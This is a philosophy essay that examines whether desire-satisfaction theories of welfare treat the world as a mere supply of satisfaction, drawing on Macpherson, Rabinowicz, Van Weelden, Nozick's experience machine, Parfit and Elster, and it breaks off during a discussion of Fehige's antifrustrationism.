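# Do preference-satisfaction theories of value reduce the world to a means of satisfaction?

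## Preference-satisfaction theories and the charge against them

Preference-satisfaction theories are accounts of welfare, or how well a person's life goes for that person. On the simplest version, which Heathwood (2016) defines in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, getting what one wants is good in itself for a person, and failing to get it is bad in itself. Philosophers also call the view the desire theory or preferentism. Its rivals include hedonism, on which only pleasure is good in itself, and objective-list theories. Defenders of objective-list theories, as Baber (2011) explains in *Preference-Satisfaction*, count a variety of things as valuable whatever attitude people take to them; knowledge and friendship are the usual examples. The desire theory has a large following in economics and philosophy. Critics have raised what can be called the resource charge, that the theory leaves the world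 valuable only as a supply of satisfaction, and the person only as its consumer.

Before the twentieth century the theory had few defenders. Plato gave a version of it to Callicles, Socrates' opponent in the *Gorgias*, who thought that a person should let his desires grow as large as possible and satisfy them all. Hobbes was more sympathetic, and wrote that people call good whatever they desire. But the theory became established mostly through economics. In 1920, A. C. Pigou still believed that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he needed something measurable, so he proposed to approach those states through money, and therefore through the desires it reveals. Heathwood reports that later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of desires as welfare itself rather than as a sign of it.

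Suppose Ruth planted a walnut tree behind a house she has since sold, and she wants the tree to live. Her preference is an attitude of wanting one state of affairs, or of wanting it more than another ("desire" is used here as a synonym). Satisfaction is the fact that the wanted state of affairs obtains, so Ruth's preference is satisfied if the tree is alive, even if she doesn't know this and feels nothing when the tree survives a storm. Felt satisfaction, by contrast, is the contentment she would feel if the new owner sent her a photograph of the tree. She could feel it even if the photograph were old and the tree had since died.

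Preferences also vary in strength, which can be measured by what a person would give up to satisfy them. In *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, Philips recalls that he and his student friends used to rate first kisses, Bergman films and dives into cool pools in bites of a certain hamburger. They thought they were measuring the intensity of pleasure, but he later came to think they were measuring how many bites each of them would sacrifice for each experience. Ruth would give up a weekend away to pay for a tree surgeon, but she would not miss her daughter's wedding for it, so the tree matters to her more than the weekend and less than the wedding. Most desire theorists hold that satisfying a stronger desire benefits the person more, though they usually count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. On this view, someone who wants snow only for a skiing trip gains nothing from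 it once she has cancelled the trip.

### Three claims that often travel together

Discussions of the theory tend to mix three claims. The first is that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The second, called welfarism, is that only welfare has final value, which is the value something has for its own sake and not as a means to something else, so states of affairs should be judged only by the welfare in them. The third is that fairness requires comparing how far different people get what they want when deciding whether someone has less than her share.

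A person can hold any of these claims without the others. Ruth might think that the tree's survival is good for her because she wants it, and also that a healthy tree is good regardless of who wants it. She would then accept the desire theory of welfare but reject welfarism. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, accepted welfarism but rejected the desire theory, because he identified welfare with pleasure. Someone who accepts both might still believe that a fair society should look at people's incomes and liberties, and leave the satisfaction they get from these up to them. These distinctions matter for the charge because a critic who shows that something besides welfare has value refutes welfarism but may leave the desire theory intact.

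### The theory's appeal and its forms

Preference-satisfaction theories appeal partly because they respect people's own judgement. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Heathwood quotes, called the principle behind them "preference autonomy": the final test of what is good or bad for an individual can only be that individual's own wants. Applying this idea to ethics, in a passage that Heath (1988) reproduces, Harsanyi asks an impartial observer to judge an action's consequences by the attitudes and desires of the people it affects, not by the observer's own tastes. Philips thinks this fits with democratic impulses. Stock-car racing is as good as poetry for those who prefer it, and better taste gives nobody the right to run other people's lives.

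The theory also explains why a person's good is not alien to her. Peter Railton held that, on any account of welfare, what is valuable in itself for a person must connect with what she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that a gift benefits someone if it doesn't appeal to her and never will. This poses some difficulty for objective-list theories, which imply that a hermit with no interest in friendship is missing a good. Desire theorists can say that friendship looks like a universal good because nearly everyone wants it, and that the hermit is an exception.

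Philips objects from the opposite direction. A severely depressed person may want above all to stay in bed, and may not care about her health. Philips asks whether she is better off sick in bed than well and walking in the woods. Heathwood draws a distinction that helps here, though he applies it to a different case, in which a man craves a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed an allergy to cherries. Eating the pie is good in itself for him because he wants it, but bad for him all things considered because it will frustrate his later desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike. Similarly, staying in bed may be bad for the depressed person all things considered if it deprives her of much that she will want next year. But if she would never come to want anything else, this reply fails, and a theorist who counts only her actual desires has to accept that staying in bed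 is best for her.

The theory also seems to make very different lives comparable, though this is the least secure of its advantages. A monk and a surgeon may share hardly any goals, yet each has preferences and gets more or less of what he wants. Philips imagines a rural gardener who has few preferences and satisfies most of them, and an urban professional who satisfies many more but also fails at more. With invented numbers, the gardener might satisfy 9 preferences out of 10 and the professional 60 out of 100. The gardener then has the better ratio (90 per cent against 60), but the professional has the better balance of satisfactions over frustrations (20 against 8). The bare idea that welfare is preference satisfaction does not settle which figure to use. A theorist who subtracts frustrations from satisfactions will rank the professional higher, but must then explain how to count preferences,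 since the wish for a quiet life might be one preference or many.

Preference-satisfaction theories differ in which desires they count and how they combine them. Some theorists count the desires people actually have. Others, following a suggestion of Henry Sidgwick's, count the desires people would have if they knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts. A man who wants a pie he is allergic to, for example, would probably not want it if he knew about the allergy. But an informed desire can be as alien to a person as any item on an objective list. James Griffin remarked that nobody would do him a favour by giving him caviar now, even if he would love it with a better education. Railton's remedy is to ask what the informed self would want for the actual, uninformed one. Philips worries instead that restricting the theory to rational preferences gives up its democratic appeal, because poetry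 may turn out to be better than pushpin. To combine desires, theorists can add up the satisfactions and subtract the frustrations within a life, or ask which whole life the person most wants to lead. The answers can differ, since a person may prefer a life with less satisfaction in it.

### Satisfaction without the feeling, and the feeling without satisfaction

The gap between satisfying a desire and feeling satisfied is widest in a case from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists offer to float you in a tank with electrodes on your brain and give you whatever experiences you desire, for life. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick presumed that most people would refuse, and many philosophers have taken the refusal as a strong reason to reject hedonism. A desire theorist can agree with them. If a woman in the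 tank wanted to write a novel, her desire remains unsatisfied, because she has written nothing, even though she feels as if she has. If she only ever wanted the feeling, the tank gives her what she wants, and the theory gives no reason to pity her.

A variant by Eden Lin, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) summarise in *Freebie Problem*, removes the element of choice. Two people have lives that feel exactly the same, but one of them spends his in an experience machine. Suppose both wanted real friends. Only the one outside the machine had any, and a desire theorist can say on that ground alone that his life went better.

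People may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they value reality, or because they dislike giving up the life they have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. To test this, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the case. He asked 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each of three versions, to imagine learning that their lives so far had taken place inside a machine and being offered the chance to unplug. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent preferred to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco, half still did. De Brigard concluded that Nozick's case is no evidence that people value contact with reality, and he maintains that position in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he also cites aversion to risk. However, groups of 24 give only rough estimates. The design is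 also flawed because it makes the machine the familiar option, so status quo bias now favours staying in.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to design a case without the bias in either direction. Of 79 people who read Nozick's original story, only 16 per cent said they would plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 71 per cent of those who read a shorter version by Hindriks and Douven would not. Weijers then gave 82 people a story about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and who must now choose one of them for good. Just over half said the machine would be best for Boris. Weijers concluded that his fairer case gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to welfare.

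But Boris had also had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. A respondent could care about reality and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore ran the story again with 81 people and made the two lives equally enjoyable. This time 73 chose reality for Boris. Of the other eight, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or had believed, contrary to the story, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The form had no box for "it makes no difference", the answer expected from a hedonist, but only one of the 73 wrote that this was their view. When the two lives are equally pleasant, even a slight concern for reality is enough to decide the answer, so Rowland's figures don't measure how strong that concern is. Together with Weijers's figures, they suggest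 that most people give reality some weight and that many would trade it for enough enjoyment. The desire theory fits that pattern well enough, because people can want contact with reality to any degree.

The theory is harder to defend when a desire is satisfied without the person feeling anything. Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but the two never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. The unrestricted theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. Ruth's tree raises the same doubt if she never has news of it. Some desire theorists accept this result. Others add the condition that a person benefits only if she is aware of getting what she wants, but this implies that a spouse's affair would do no harm if it never came to light. Even with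 this condition, believing that a desire is satisfied is not enough, since the woman in the tank is sure that she has written a novel and her certainty does not satisfy her desire to write one.

### The resource charge

So the charge cannot be that the theory treats the world as a source of pleasant feelings. That complaint applies to hedonism. The desire theorist insists that the tree must actually live, and the critic's reply is that it still counts for the wrong reason. Ruth cares about the tree. On the theory, the critic objects, what matters is that Ruth gets what she wants, and the tree's part in this is to supply it. In full the charge has four premises:

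1. Only satisfaction has final value.
2. So everything else matters only as a means to satisfaction.
3. So a person matters only as the place where satisfaction occurs, and stands to the world as a consumer stands to goods.
4. Meaning, the pursuit of goods, and self-respect require another relation to the world.

If all four are true, anyone who accepts a preference-satisfaction theory accepts a picture of human life that has no room for some of the things people most need from life. The parts of this charge come from several authors who had different targets. John Rawls's part, for instance, began as a criticism of utilitarianism.

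Premise 1 asserts more than a theory of welfare. A critic needs both the desire theory and welfarism to reach it, and many people hold the first without the second. A more cautious version, that only satisfaction has final value *for a person*, fits the desire theory by itself but supports weaker conclusions. The tree would be good for Ruth only as a means, which leaves open whether it is good in some other way. The step to premise 2 also depends on whether what is good for Ruth is the tree, because she wants it, or her getting what she wants. Premise 4 is a claim about what people need, not about the theory, and a critic has to defend it separately for meaning, pursuit and self-respect.

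The word "consumer" in premise 3 appears in an early version of the complaint by C. B. Macpherson, a political theorist at the University of Toronto. Damico (1984), in *Liberal Still*, dates Macpherson's essay, "The Maximization of Democracy", to 1967. In *Maksimalizacija demokracije*, the essay's Croatian translation, Macpherson argues that defenders of Western liberal democracy justify it by claiming that it maximises both people's utilities, that is, their satisfactions, and their powers to use and develop their human capacities. He argues that making the maximising of utilities the ultimate justification of a society means seeing man as essentially a consumer, a bundle of appetites that demand satisfaction.

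Macpherson thought this picture of man was fairly new. He wrote that from Aristotle until the seventeenth century, the more usual view was that the human essence lay in purposeful activity. With the rise of market society, that view turned almost into its opposite. Man came to be seen as an infinite consumer, and therefore an infinite appropriator, since endless desires require endless means. Nineteenth-century writers as different as John Stuart Mill, Carlyle and Marx rebelled against this picture. They saw man instead as, in Macpherson's words, "a doer, an exerter and developer and enjoyer of his human capacities" (quoted in Lindsay 2012, *Possessive Individualism at 50*). But Mill, the philosopher T. H. Green and the liberal-democratic tradition after them kept the idea of man as a consumer alongside this one, which Macpherson judged an uneasy compromise.

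His objection was partly political. He argued that once people believe unlimited desire is natural and rational, they establish a right of unlimited appropriation; ownership of the means of labour then becomes concentrated, and those without such means must hand over part of their powers to the owners. He also had a logical objection to the claim about utilities. The satisfactions that different people get from different things do not fit on a single scale, so nobody can add them up or show that the market produces the largest total. Philips's difficulty with the gardener and the professional is related to this objection.

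Macpherson's essay is a limited argument against preference-satisfaction theories, because its target was Bentham's utilitarianism and the market society it served to justify. A desire theorist need not suppose that desires are unlimited, or that they are mostly desires to consume. Ruth does not want to consume her tree, and a person can want to do the work of writing a novel as easily as she can want to own one. If the theory still makes people into consumers, it must do so through the role it gives to satisfaction, whatever people want. Macpherson does make an argument of that kind, since he starts from satisfaction as the *ultimate* justification of a society. But treating satisfaction that way is welfarism, which a theory of welfare alone does not include.

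Damico also argues that Macpherson moves too quickly from Locke's individual, who bears rights, to Bentham's, who consumes utilities. In the liberal tradition that Damico defends, people have rights before anyone calculates satisfactions, and they keep them whether or not they use them to develop their capacities. The choice between consumer and doer is therefore incomplete. He cites Mill's remark, about votes for women, that it benefits human beings to take off their fetters even if they have no desire to walk. On Damico's view, they have a claim to be rid of the fetters even if they never want to walk, whereas a desire theorist might try to explain the benefit by their wanting to walk later.

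## Whether the value lies in the thing wanted or in getting it

Suppose people want the rainforest to survive, for its own sake, and it does. A preference-satisfaction theorist holds that something good has happened, but the good could be either that the forest is still there or that people have got what they wanted. Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens* ("Value Based on Preference"), uses this example to separate two theories that usually go by the same name. As long as people want the forest to survive, neither fact can be true without the other, but they are still different facts, since people might have wanted something else.

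In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) use a dialogue to set out their disagreement about what has intrinsic value. Österberg assigns it to "the circumstance that our (intrinsic) desires and preferences be satisfied", and Rabinowicz to "those states that are the objects of our (intrinsic) preferences and desires" (both quoted in McNaughton and Garrard's 1996 commentary on the paper). An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Rabinowicz credits the distinction to Österberg, his colleague at Uppsala.

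The dialogue concerns preference utilitarianism, and therefore the value of states of affairs in general. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, asks the same question about welfare. When a person wants some state of affairs and it obtains, there are two answers:

- **Object view:** the state of affairs is good in itself for the person, because she wants it.
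- **Satisfaction view** (Van Weelden's "combo view"): what is good in itself for the person is the compound fact that she wants the state of affairs and it obtains.

On the object view, the survival of Ruth's walnut tree is good for her because she wants it to survive. On the satisfaction view, the good for her is the combination of her wanting the tree to survive and its surviving, not its survival alone. So the cautious version of premise 1, that only satisfaction has final value for a person, is true on the satisfaction view and false on the object view. A critic pressing the resource charge against all desire theorists must show either that the object view is untenable or that it leads to the same problem.

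### Desire in the background

Ann lives beside a polluted river and wants it clean. When she decides to sign a petition, she thinks about the foam on the water and the fish that used to live there, not about her desire for a clean river or how signing would help satisfy it. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in "Backgrounding Desire" (1990) that people often act on their desires in this way. Even if every action comes from a desire, the person acting need not consider that desire. It can stay in the background while she attends to whatever seems desirable about the thing she wants.

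Some desires do come to the foreground. A smoker who slips out of a meeting may treat his craving as a nuisance, in which case his aim is to satisfy it. Other people's desires are a different case because, as Pettit and Smith point out, anyone who wants to take them into account has to think about them. If Ann's brother doesn't care about rivers but would like to do something for her, he must ask himself what she wants.

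Mark Schroeder makes a parallel claim about reasons in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). Ronnie wants to dance, and there will be dancing at a party. Schroeder holds that Ronnie's reason to go is that there will be dancing. Ronnie's desire explains why this is a reason for him and might not be one for a friend who hates dancing, but the desire is not part of the reason. Leaving the desire out fits Ronnie's psychology better, since the dancing is what appeals to him.

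Van Weelden treats the object view as the counterpart of Schroeder's position. On this view, Ronnie's desires determine everything that is good for him, but a list of those goods need not mention his desires. In principle, every item on the list could lie outside his mind, whereas on the satisfaction view every item lies at least partly inside his mind.

Rabinowicz builds an argument on the same observation. He proposes, as a minimal condition on a theory of value, that when a person's choice affects nobody else, and she is informed, rational and has thought carefully, the outcome she ought to bring about according to the theory should be the one she is trying to bring about. Suppose she wants to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity. On the object view, the understanding she is after is itself valuable. On the satisfaction view, only the fulfilment of her desire is valuable,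 and she may be indifferent to that. Her desire to understand relativity is not conditional on her having that desire.

A defender of the satisfaction view can answer that the distinction makes no practical difference, but this holds only while a person's desires stay fixed. In that case, someone who gets the understanding she wants also satisfies a desire, so aiming at satisfaction would not lead her to do anything that her curiosity would not. If she could also acquire a different desire and satisfy that one, the two aims could lead her to act differently.

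Rabinowicz also adapts an argument that Joseph Butler made against hedonism in the eighteenth century. If a person's only desire were that her desires be satisfied, she would have nothing to satisfy. The satisfaction view therefore depends on people continuing to care about things like forests and physics, while denying that these have value in themselves, a dependence Rabinowicz calls parasitic. A satisfaction theorist can reply that she is explaining what makes a life good, not advising anyone to aim at satisfaction. This is reasonable, but she thereby concedes that nobody could live by the theory's account of value alone.

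### Van Weelden's argument that the satisfaction view is not subjective

The desire theory is the standard example of a subjective theory of welfare. Van Weelden argues that the satisfaction view isn't subjective, and he tries two accounts of what "subjective" means.

He prefers the account on which people can make things good for themselves by caring about them. Evangeline, for example, wants to meet the actor William Shatner, and the meeting would do nothing for her if she didn't want it. On the object view, her desire makes the meeting good for her. On the satisfaction view, the meeting is still not good in itself for her. The combination of her desire and the meeting is good, but it would be good whatever she thought of the combination, so her desire is part of the good thing and not what makes it good.

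If the compound is good for Evangeline because she also wants her desires to be satisfied, this is the object view again, one level up, with the satisfaction of her first desire as the thing wanted. And if the satisfaction of this further desire is good only because of yet another desire, the series never ends.

The philosopher Wayne Sumner instead defines subjective theories as those on which nothing benefits a person unless she has some favourable attitude towards it. The object view meets this definition, since Evangeline wants the meeting. But she may have no favourable attitude towards the conjunction "I want to meet Shatner and I do meet him", and most people don't want conjunctions of that kind. So the satisfaction view fails this test too, and turns out to be an objective-list theory with a single item on its list. Van Weelden calls this the problem of creeping objectivism. Some objective-list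 theorists already count desire satisfaction as one good among several, so the satisfaction theorist also has to explain why it should be the only one.

Van Weelden thinks the difference between the two views matters even if they give the same verdicts about who is well off, and invents a third theory to show why. On this theory, things are good for people if and only if William Shatner wants them for those people. If Shatner is benevolent and wants everyone to have exactly what they themselves want, the theory could agree with the desire theory about every life. It would still be absurd, because it gives a ridiculous explanation of why those lives go well.

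His argument is more convincing on the first account than on Sumner's. If caring about things is supposed to make them good, satisfaction theorists do have to give up that idea. But Sumner's condition addresses the worry that a person's good might be alien to her, and Railton's version requires only that her good *connect* with what she would find attractive. The compound does, because it contains the meeting that Evangeline longs for. A satisfaction theorist could therefore accept the label "objective" and still say that a person's good is never alien to her.

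McNaughton and Garrard report that Torbjörn Tännsjö made the same accusation against the object view, which he considers an objective list of valuable things joined to a theory about how preferences get things onto the list. Rabinowicz replies that no sharp line separates a theory of what has value from a theory of what value is. Van Weelden would answer that the second part is what counts, since a theory is subjective because of how it explains value.

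### The case for the satisfaction view

One argument for the satisfaction view starts from the idea that a thing's value in itself can depend only on what the thing is like in itself. A clean river is the same whether or not Ann wants it clean. If its being clean is good for her only when she wants it, the value seems to depend on something outside the river. The compound fact that Ann wants the river clean and it is clean avoids this difficulty because it includes her desire.

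Van Weelden answers that a thing's final value need not depend only on its internal features. The view that it must is especially doubtful for welfare, because being good *for Ann* involves a relation to Ann on any theory. Rabinowicz instead distinguishes the features for which people value a thing from whatever gives it value. Ann values the clean river for its fish and clear water, which are features of the river. Her desire gives these features their value, but it isn't one of the things she values the river for. In a comparison Rabinowicz borrows from Krister Bykvist, a convention fixes how long a metre is, but a one-metre umbrella would keep its length if people had adopted a different convention.

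The comparison commits Rabinowicz to the surprising view that actual preferences fix what is valuable even in imagined situations where nobody has those preferences. If people now want the rainforest to survive even in a world where nobody cared about it, then its survival there would be valuable, although it would satisfy no one. He counts this as an advantage because his version of the object view avoids a common complaint against preference utilitarianism, that nature would lose its value if people stopped caring about it.

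McNaughton and Garrard think Rabinowicz's view avoids the complaint by ceasing to be utilitarian. A utilitarian is supposed to care about how well lives go, but on his view a world without sentient beings could be valuable. Van Roojen (1996) adds that this view can imply that we should give people in an imagined situation what *actual* people would want there, even if the people in that situation want something else. The satisfaction view does not imply this, because what matters on that view is what the people in each situation want. This is a serious point in favour of the satisfaction view for anyone who came to the theory out of concern for other people's welfare.

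Rabinowicz traces the disagreement to two pictures of moral concern. A participant takes on other people's desires, so he wants the forest to survive because they do. A spectator stands back and wishes them well without sharing their desires, and he sees good in their getting what they want. McNaughton and Garrard doubt that standing back leads to the satisfaction view. They ask why a spectator who is too detached to see anything good in the forest should still see something good in people's getting what they want. They suggest that welfarism is the more likely source, since someone who already believes that only welfare matters, and then identifies welfare with satisfaction, will arrive at the satisfaction view without taking up the spectator's position.

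### Means and parts

The satisfaction theorist accepts premise 1, at least for what is good for a person. Premise 2, that everything else matters only as a means to satisfaction, is supposed to follow from it. But as the theory defines it, satisfaction consists of Ann's wanting the river clean and the river's being clean, so the clean river is part of what is good for her, not a cause of it. The treatment plant that removes the sewage, by contrast, is a means to a clean river. Ann would lose nothing without the plant if the river could become clean some other way, but her desire for a clean river could not be satisfied without the clean river.

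The inference is sound against a theory on which felt satisfaction is the good, because a drug might cause the same feeling as the river. It fails against both the satisfaction view and the object view, though for a simpler reason in the case of the object view. As van Roojen points out, if the wanted things themselves make up a person's good, then someone who cares about her and wishes for those things does not wish for them merely as instruments.

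The difference between a means and a part may not impress a critic much. On the satisfaction view, the clean river is part of something good but has no final value of its own. Rabinowicz asks what the point of fulfilling people's desires is if everything they desire is worthless. He can understand the view that getting what one wants is one valuable thing among others, but not the view that it is the only one. A satisfaction theorist can reply that a whole may have a value that its parts lack separately, just as a joke can be funny although none of its words is funny alone. A satisfaction theorist who rejects welfarism can also hold that a clean river is valuable in its own right.

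Only premise 2's complaint about replaceability remains. If satisfaction is the only kind of good, then a clean river and a new piano are two sources of the same good, and Ann should be indifferent between them whenever she wants them equally. The object view looks better here because it allows many different goods. On that view, if Ann lost the river and gained the piano, she would lose one good and gain a different one, even if she ended up equally well off.

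The strength of a desire still determines how much each good matters. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, distinguish two roles that desire might have. It might only be a condition of value, so that nothing is valuable unless somebody wants it, or it might also be the measure of how valuable things are. Someone could accept the condition and reject the measure, but then a thing of enormous value would become worthless as soon as the last faint desire for it disappeared. Most desire theorists keep the measure, so they also keep the trade between the river and the piano.

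### Changing the want instead of the river

Trading away a desire is stranger than trading one wanted thing for another. Suppose that Ann's desire for a clean river has a strength of 10, and that cleaning it would leave other desires of hers, with a total strength of 3, unsatisfied. A pill would make her want the river dirty just as strongly, and taking it would leave desires with a total strength of only 1 unsatisfied. Unlike the tank in Nozick's story, the pill would not deceive her, because she would really have the dirty river she wanted.

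Whether the pill is better for her depends on which desires count. The table gives three possibilities, on the assumption that frustrating a desire is as bad as satisfying it is good.

| Desires that count | Clean the river | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Those she would have in each outcome | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Those she has now | 10 − 3 = 7 | −10 − 1 = −11 |
| Both | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 10 − 1 = −1 |

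The object view and the satisfaction view give the same figures. If the desires in each outcome count, the object theorist must say that a dirty river would be good for Ann after she took the pill, because she would then want it, so he also gets 9 against 7. If only her present desires count, the satisfaction theorist can say that the pill gives her nothing she wants, so he also favours cleaning. The result therefore depends on which desires count, not on whether the value lies in the object or in the satisfaction.

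Van Weelden likewise concedes that the two views may not differ about how well off anyone is, since each satisfied desire adds the same amount on both. A reviewer suggested to him that they might differ about future events. Suppose Elon wants humans to colonise Mars but has lost interest by the time they do. The object view seems to imply that the colony is good for him anyway, while a satisfaction theorist can require that the desire and its object exist at the same time. Van Weelden replies that an object theorist can add the same requirement. Elon gains nothing on either view if both include the requirement, and he gains on both if neither does.

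Rabinowicz's version of the object view gives actual preferences priority over merely possible ones, but it doesn't give present preferences priority over later ones. If Ann takes the pill, her desire for a dirty river will be as actual as her desire for a clean one was, so the priority of actual preferences doesn't protect the river. Rabinowicz would still need a rule for choosing between the two desires.

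Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, argues that changing someone's wants is sometimes the right thing to do. A teenager longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, and no lessons will help, so her parents do well to interest her in painting, sport or punk. A couple can afford only one honeymoon, and he wants the sea while she wants the mountains. A friend who could get one of them to want what the other wants would be doing them a favour. In both cases, though, the existing desires can't all be satisfied, whereas in Ann's case they can.

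Zinke then imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes every unsatisfied desire and makes its users want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they will passionately want it to be even. Someone who cares only about the total amount of satisfaction has to recommend the machine to everybody, even to people who want to keep their present desires, because the machine can remove that wish first. Zinke considers a rule that would avoid this result: satisfy the desires people actually have, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. She likes what the rule recommends but sees no way to justify it from preference utilitarianism alone. The natural justification would appeal to people's autonomy or their authorship of their own desires, and a theory on which only satisfaction matters can't give these any weight.

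A desire theorist who rejects welfarism can also value autonomy, and can refuse on that ground to slip the pill into Ann's coffee. That leaves open whether the pill would be better *for her*. Dale Dorsey designed his theory of prudence to show that people have more reason to fit the world to their desires than to fit their desires to the world. *From the Perspective of Prudence* (2024), a reply to Dorsey, defends the view that the two are equally reasonable, but admits that his view may be more intuitive.

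A better answer for Ann comes from the literature on ordinary changes of mind. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday and then, as the day approaches, coming to dread it. It seems right to ignore the old desire. R. M. Hare would have ignored it, because he counted only desires about what happens while one has them. In Ann's case, however, Hare's rule favors the pill, because it ignores her present desire about next year's river and counts next year's desire for a dirty one in full.

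But the skydiver presumably wanted to jump only if he still wanted to when the day came. Heathwood notes that some theorists discount past desires only when they are conditional in this way. Ann's desire probably isn't. If someone told her that she would stop caring about the river next year, she would not conclude that it could then stay dirty, and she might think she had better clean it soon. If her desire keeps its weight after she has lost it, both desires count, and cleaning wins by 7 to −1, as in the last row of the table. That result requires frustration to be bad in itself. If it merely failed to be good, the pill would still score 9.

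This is the most promising reply to the pill, and it suits the object view well because it follows from what Ann's desire is for. The difficulty is that a person may have unconditional desires at twenty that mean nothing to her at fifty, such as a desire for her country to have a king again. It is hard to believe that restoring the monarchy would then make her life go better.

### Parfit's addictive drug

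Unlike the pill, which replaces one desire with another, Derek Parfit's example only adds desires. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug, so that you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. He will supply as much as you need, so you can satisfy the desire at once, every day for the rest of your life. Parfit expected few people to accept, though the offer seems excellent if a life goes better the more strong desires it satisfies.

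Addicts often wish they were not addicted, so one proposal is to count only the desires that a person wants to have. Heathwood objects that some people live in the moment and never form attitudes towards their own desires, and that animals cannot form them, yet their lives can go well. Parfit's own solution was to count only desires about one's life as a whole, or a large part of it, since few people want a life organised around injections. But the same people and animals may have no desires about their whole lives. It is also unclear why a person's plan for her life should always prevail over what she wants at the moment.

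Heathwood instead asks what sort of desire the addict has. A person can want something in the sense that he is disposed to try to get it, or in the sense that it truly appeals to him. The psychologist Kent Berridge has found a similar gap between "wanting" and "liking" and thinks it helps explain addiction. If only the second sort of desire counts towards welfare, the morning injections don't add to the addict's welfare, because he is driven to take them but finds nothing attractive in them.

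This answers the case as Parfit tells it, but suppose the drug appealed to the addict every morning the way coffee appeals to other people. A desire theorist might then say that his life contains something good, and the offer would seem less absurd. People sometimes acquire new tastes on purpose, and we don't think that learning to love opera makes someone's life worse. The drug is still disturbing because it would add satisfaction without giving the person anything he now cares about. A rule that counted only present desires would explain why he should refuse it, but it would also imply that a bored teenager has nothing to gain from learning to love opera.

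### Sour grapes

Ann's pill and Parfit's drug are hypothetical, but people's wants also change to fit their circumstances without drugs. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in Sen and Williams's collection, calls the result an adaptive preference. He asks why a just society should be guided by what people want if they have adjusted their wants to what they can get. Keeping the fox away from the grapes doesn't reduce his satisfaction, since he doesn't want them. But he doesn't want them because he can't have them, so it seems wrong to use his indifference to justify keeping them from him.

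Elster distinguishes this process from others that look like it. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned something about city life, in which case he will still prefer it if he has to move back. If his preference reverses when he moves back, he was probably just getting used to wherever he was. Adaptation also differs from the deliberate self-discipline of the Stoics, who chose to want only what they could have. Adaptation happens without a person noticing and tends to make her think less of what is out of reach, whereas people practising self-discipline try to appreciate what is available. As a tentative test of whether preferences are autonomous, Elster suggests that a change in a person's options should not reverse how she ranks any two things. The fox may stop caring about fruit he can't reach, but if he used to prefer raspberries to strawberries,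 giving up on the grapes shouldn't make him prefer strawberries.

Ann's pill doesn't fit neatly into these categories. If she takes it deliberately, she knows that her preference is being changed. But the pill reverses her preference, and for peace of mind she would only need to stop minding the dirt, as a Stoic would have tried to do.

Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that people in a pre-industrial village want little and get most of it, for a total satisfaction of 100 (the numbers are invented). Industrialization makes them richer, but they also come to want far more than they can have, and the total falls to 80. By their new standards, going back to the village would be even worse, at 50. Someone who only ranks outcomes by people's preferences can't decide, because the villagers and the factory workers each prefer their own way of life. Someone who adds up satisfaction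 must choose the village, 100 against 80. Elster finds this unacceptable. The workers are more frustrated, but their wants are no longer limited to what a narrow life allows, and he thinks that such a gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction.

This is a strong objection to utilitarianism, but a desire theorist about welfare can accept most of it. She can say that the workers are worse off but freer, and that freedom matters too. She still has to explain why the fox seems badly off, and her best reply depends on what has happened to him. If he has talked himself into a false belief about how the grapes taste, a theory that counts informed desires will count his desire for them, since he would want them if he knew they were sweet. If he believes they are sweet but has stopped wanting them, and would want them again as soon as someone lowered the branch, she can say that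 he has suppressed the desire rather than lost it. If he wouldn't want them even then, he has lost his taste for grapes, and it is no longer obvious that he is missing anything.

The hard cases are those in which a person has adapted so completely that she no longer wants an education or a say in her own life. Heathwood, who is sympathetic to the desire theory, admits that it may not be able to explain what is unfortunate about these cases. A desire theorist can point to other desires the person still has that an education would have served, but there may not be enough of them.

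### Fehige's claim about extra preferences

The pill, the drug and the village examples all rely on the assumption that a satisfied desire adds something good to the world. Fehige (1998) denies this in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*. He assumes for the sake of his question that a world's value depends only on the preferences in it, and argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as having no preference. He calls this antifrustrationism. On this view, what matters is that people's preferences are not frustrated, so there is reason to satisfy existing preferences but none to create new ones in order to satisfy them.

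This view neatly answers Parfit's drug example. Satisfying the desire for the drug on thousands of mornings adds no value, so even slight trouble with the injections makes the offer a bad one. The view also removes much of the basis for the resource charge, because people are not sites for producing satisfaction if the world need not contain as much of it as possible.

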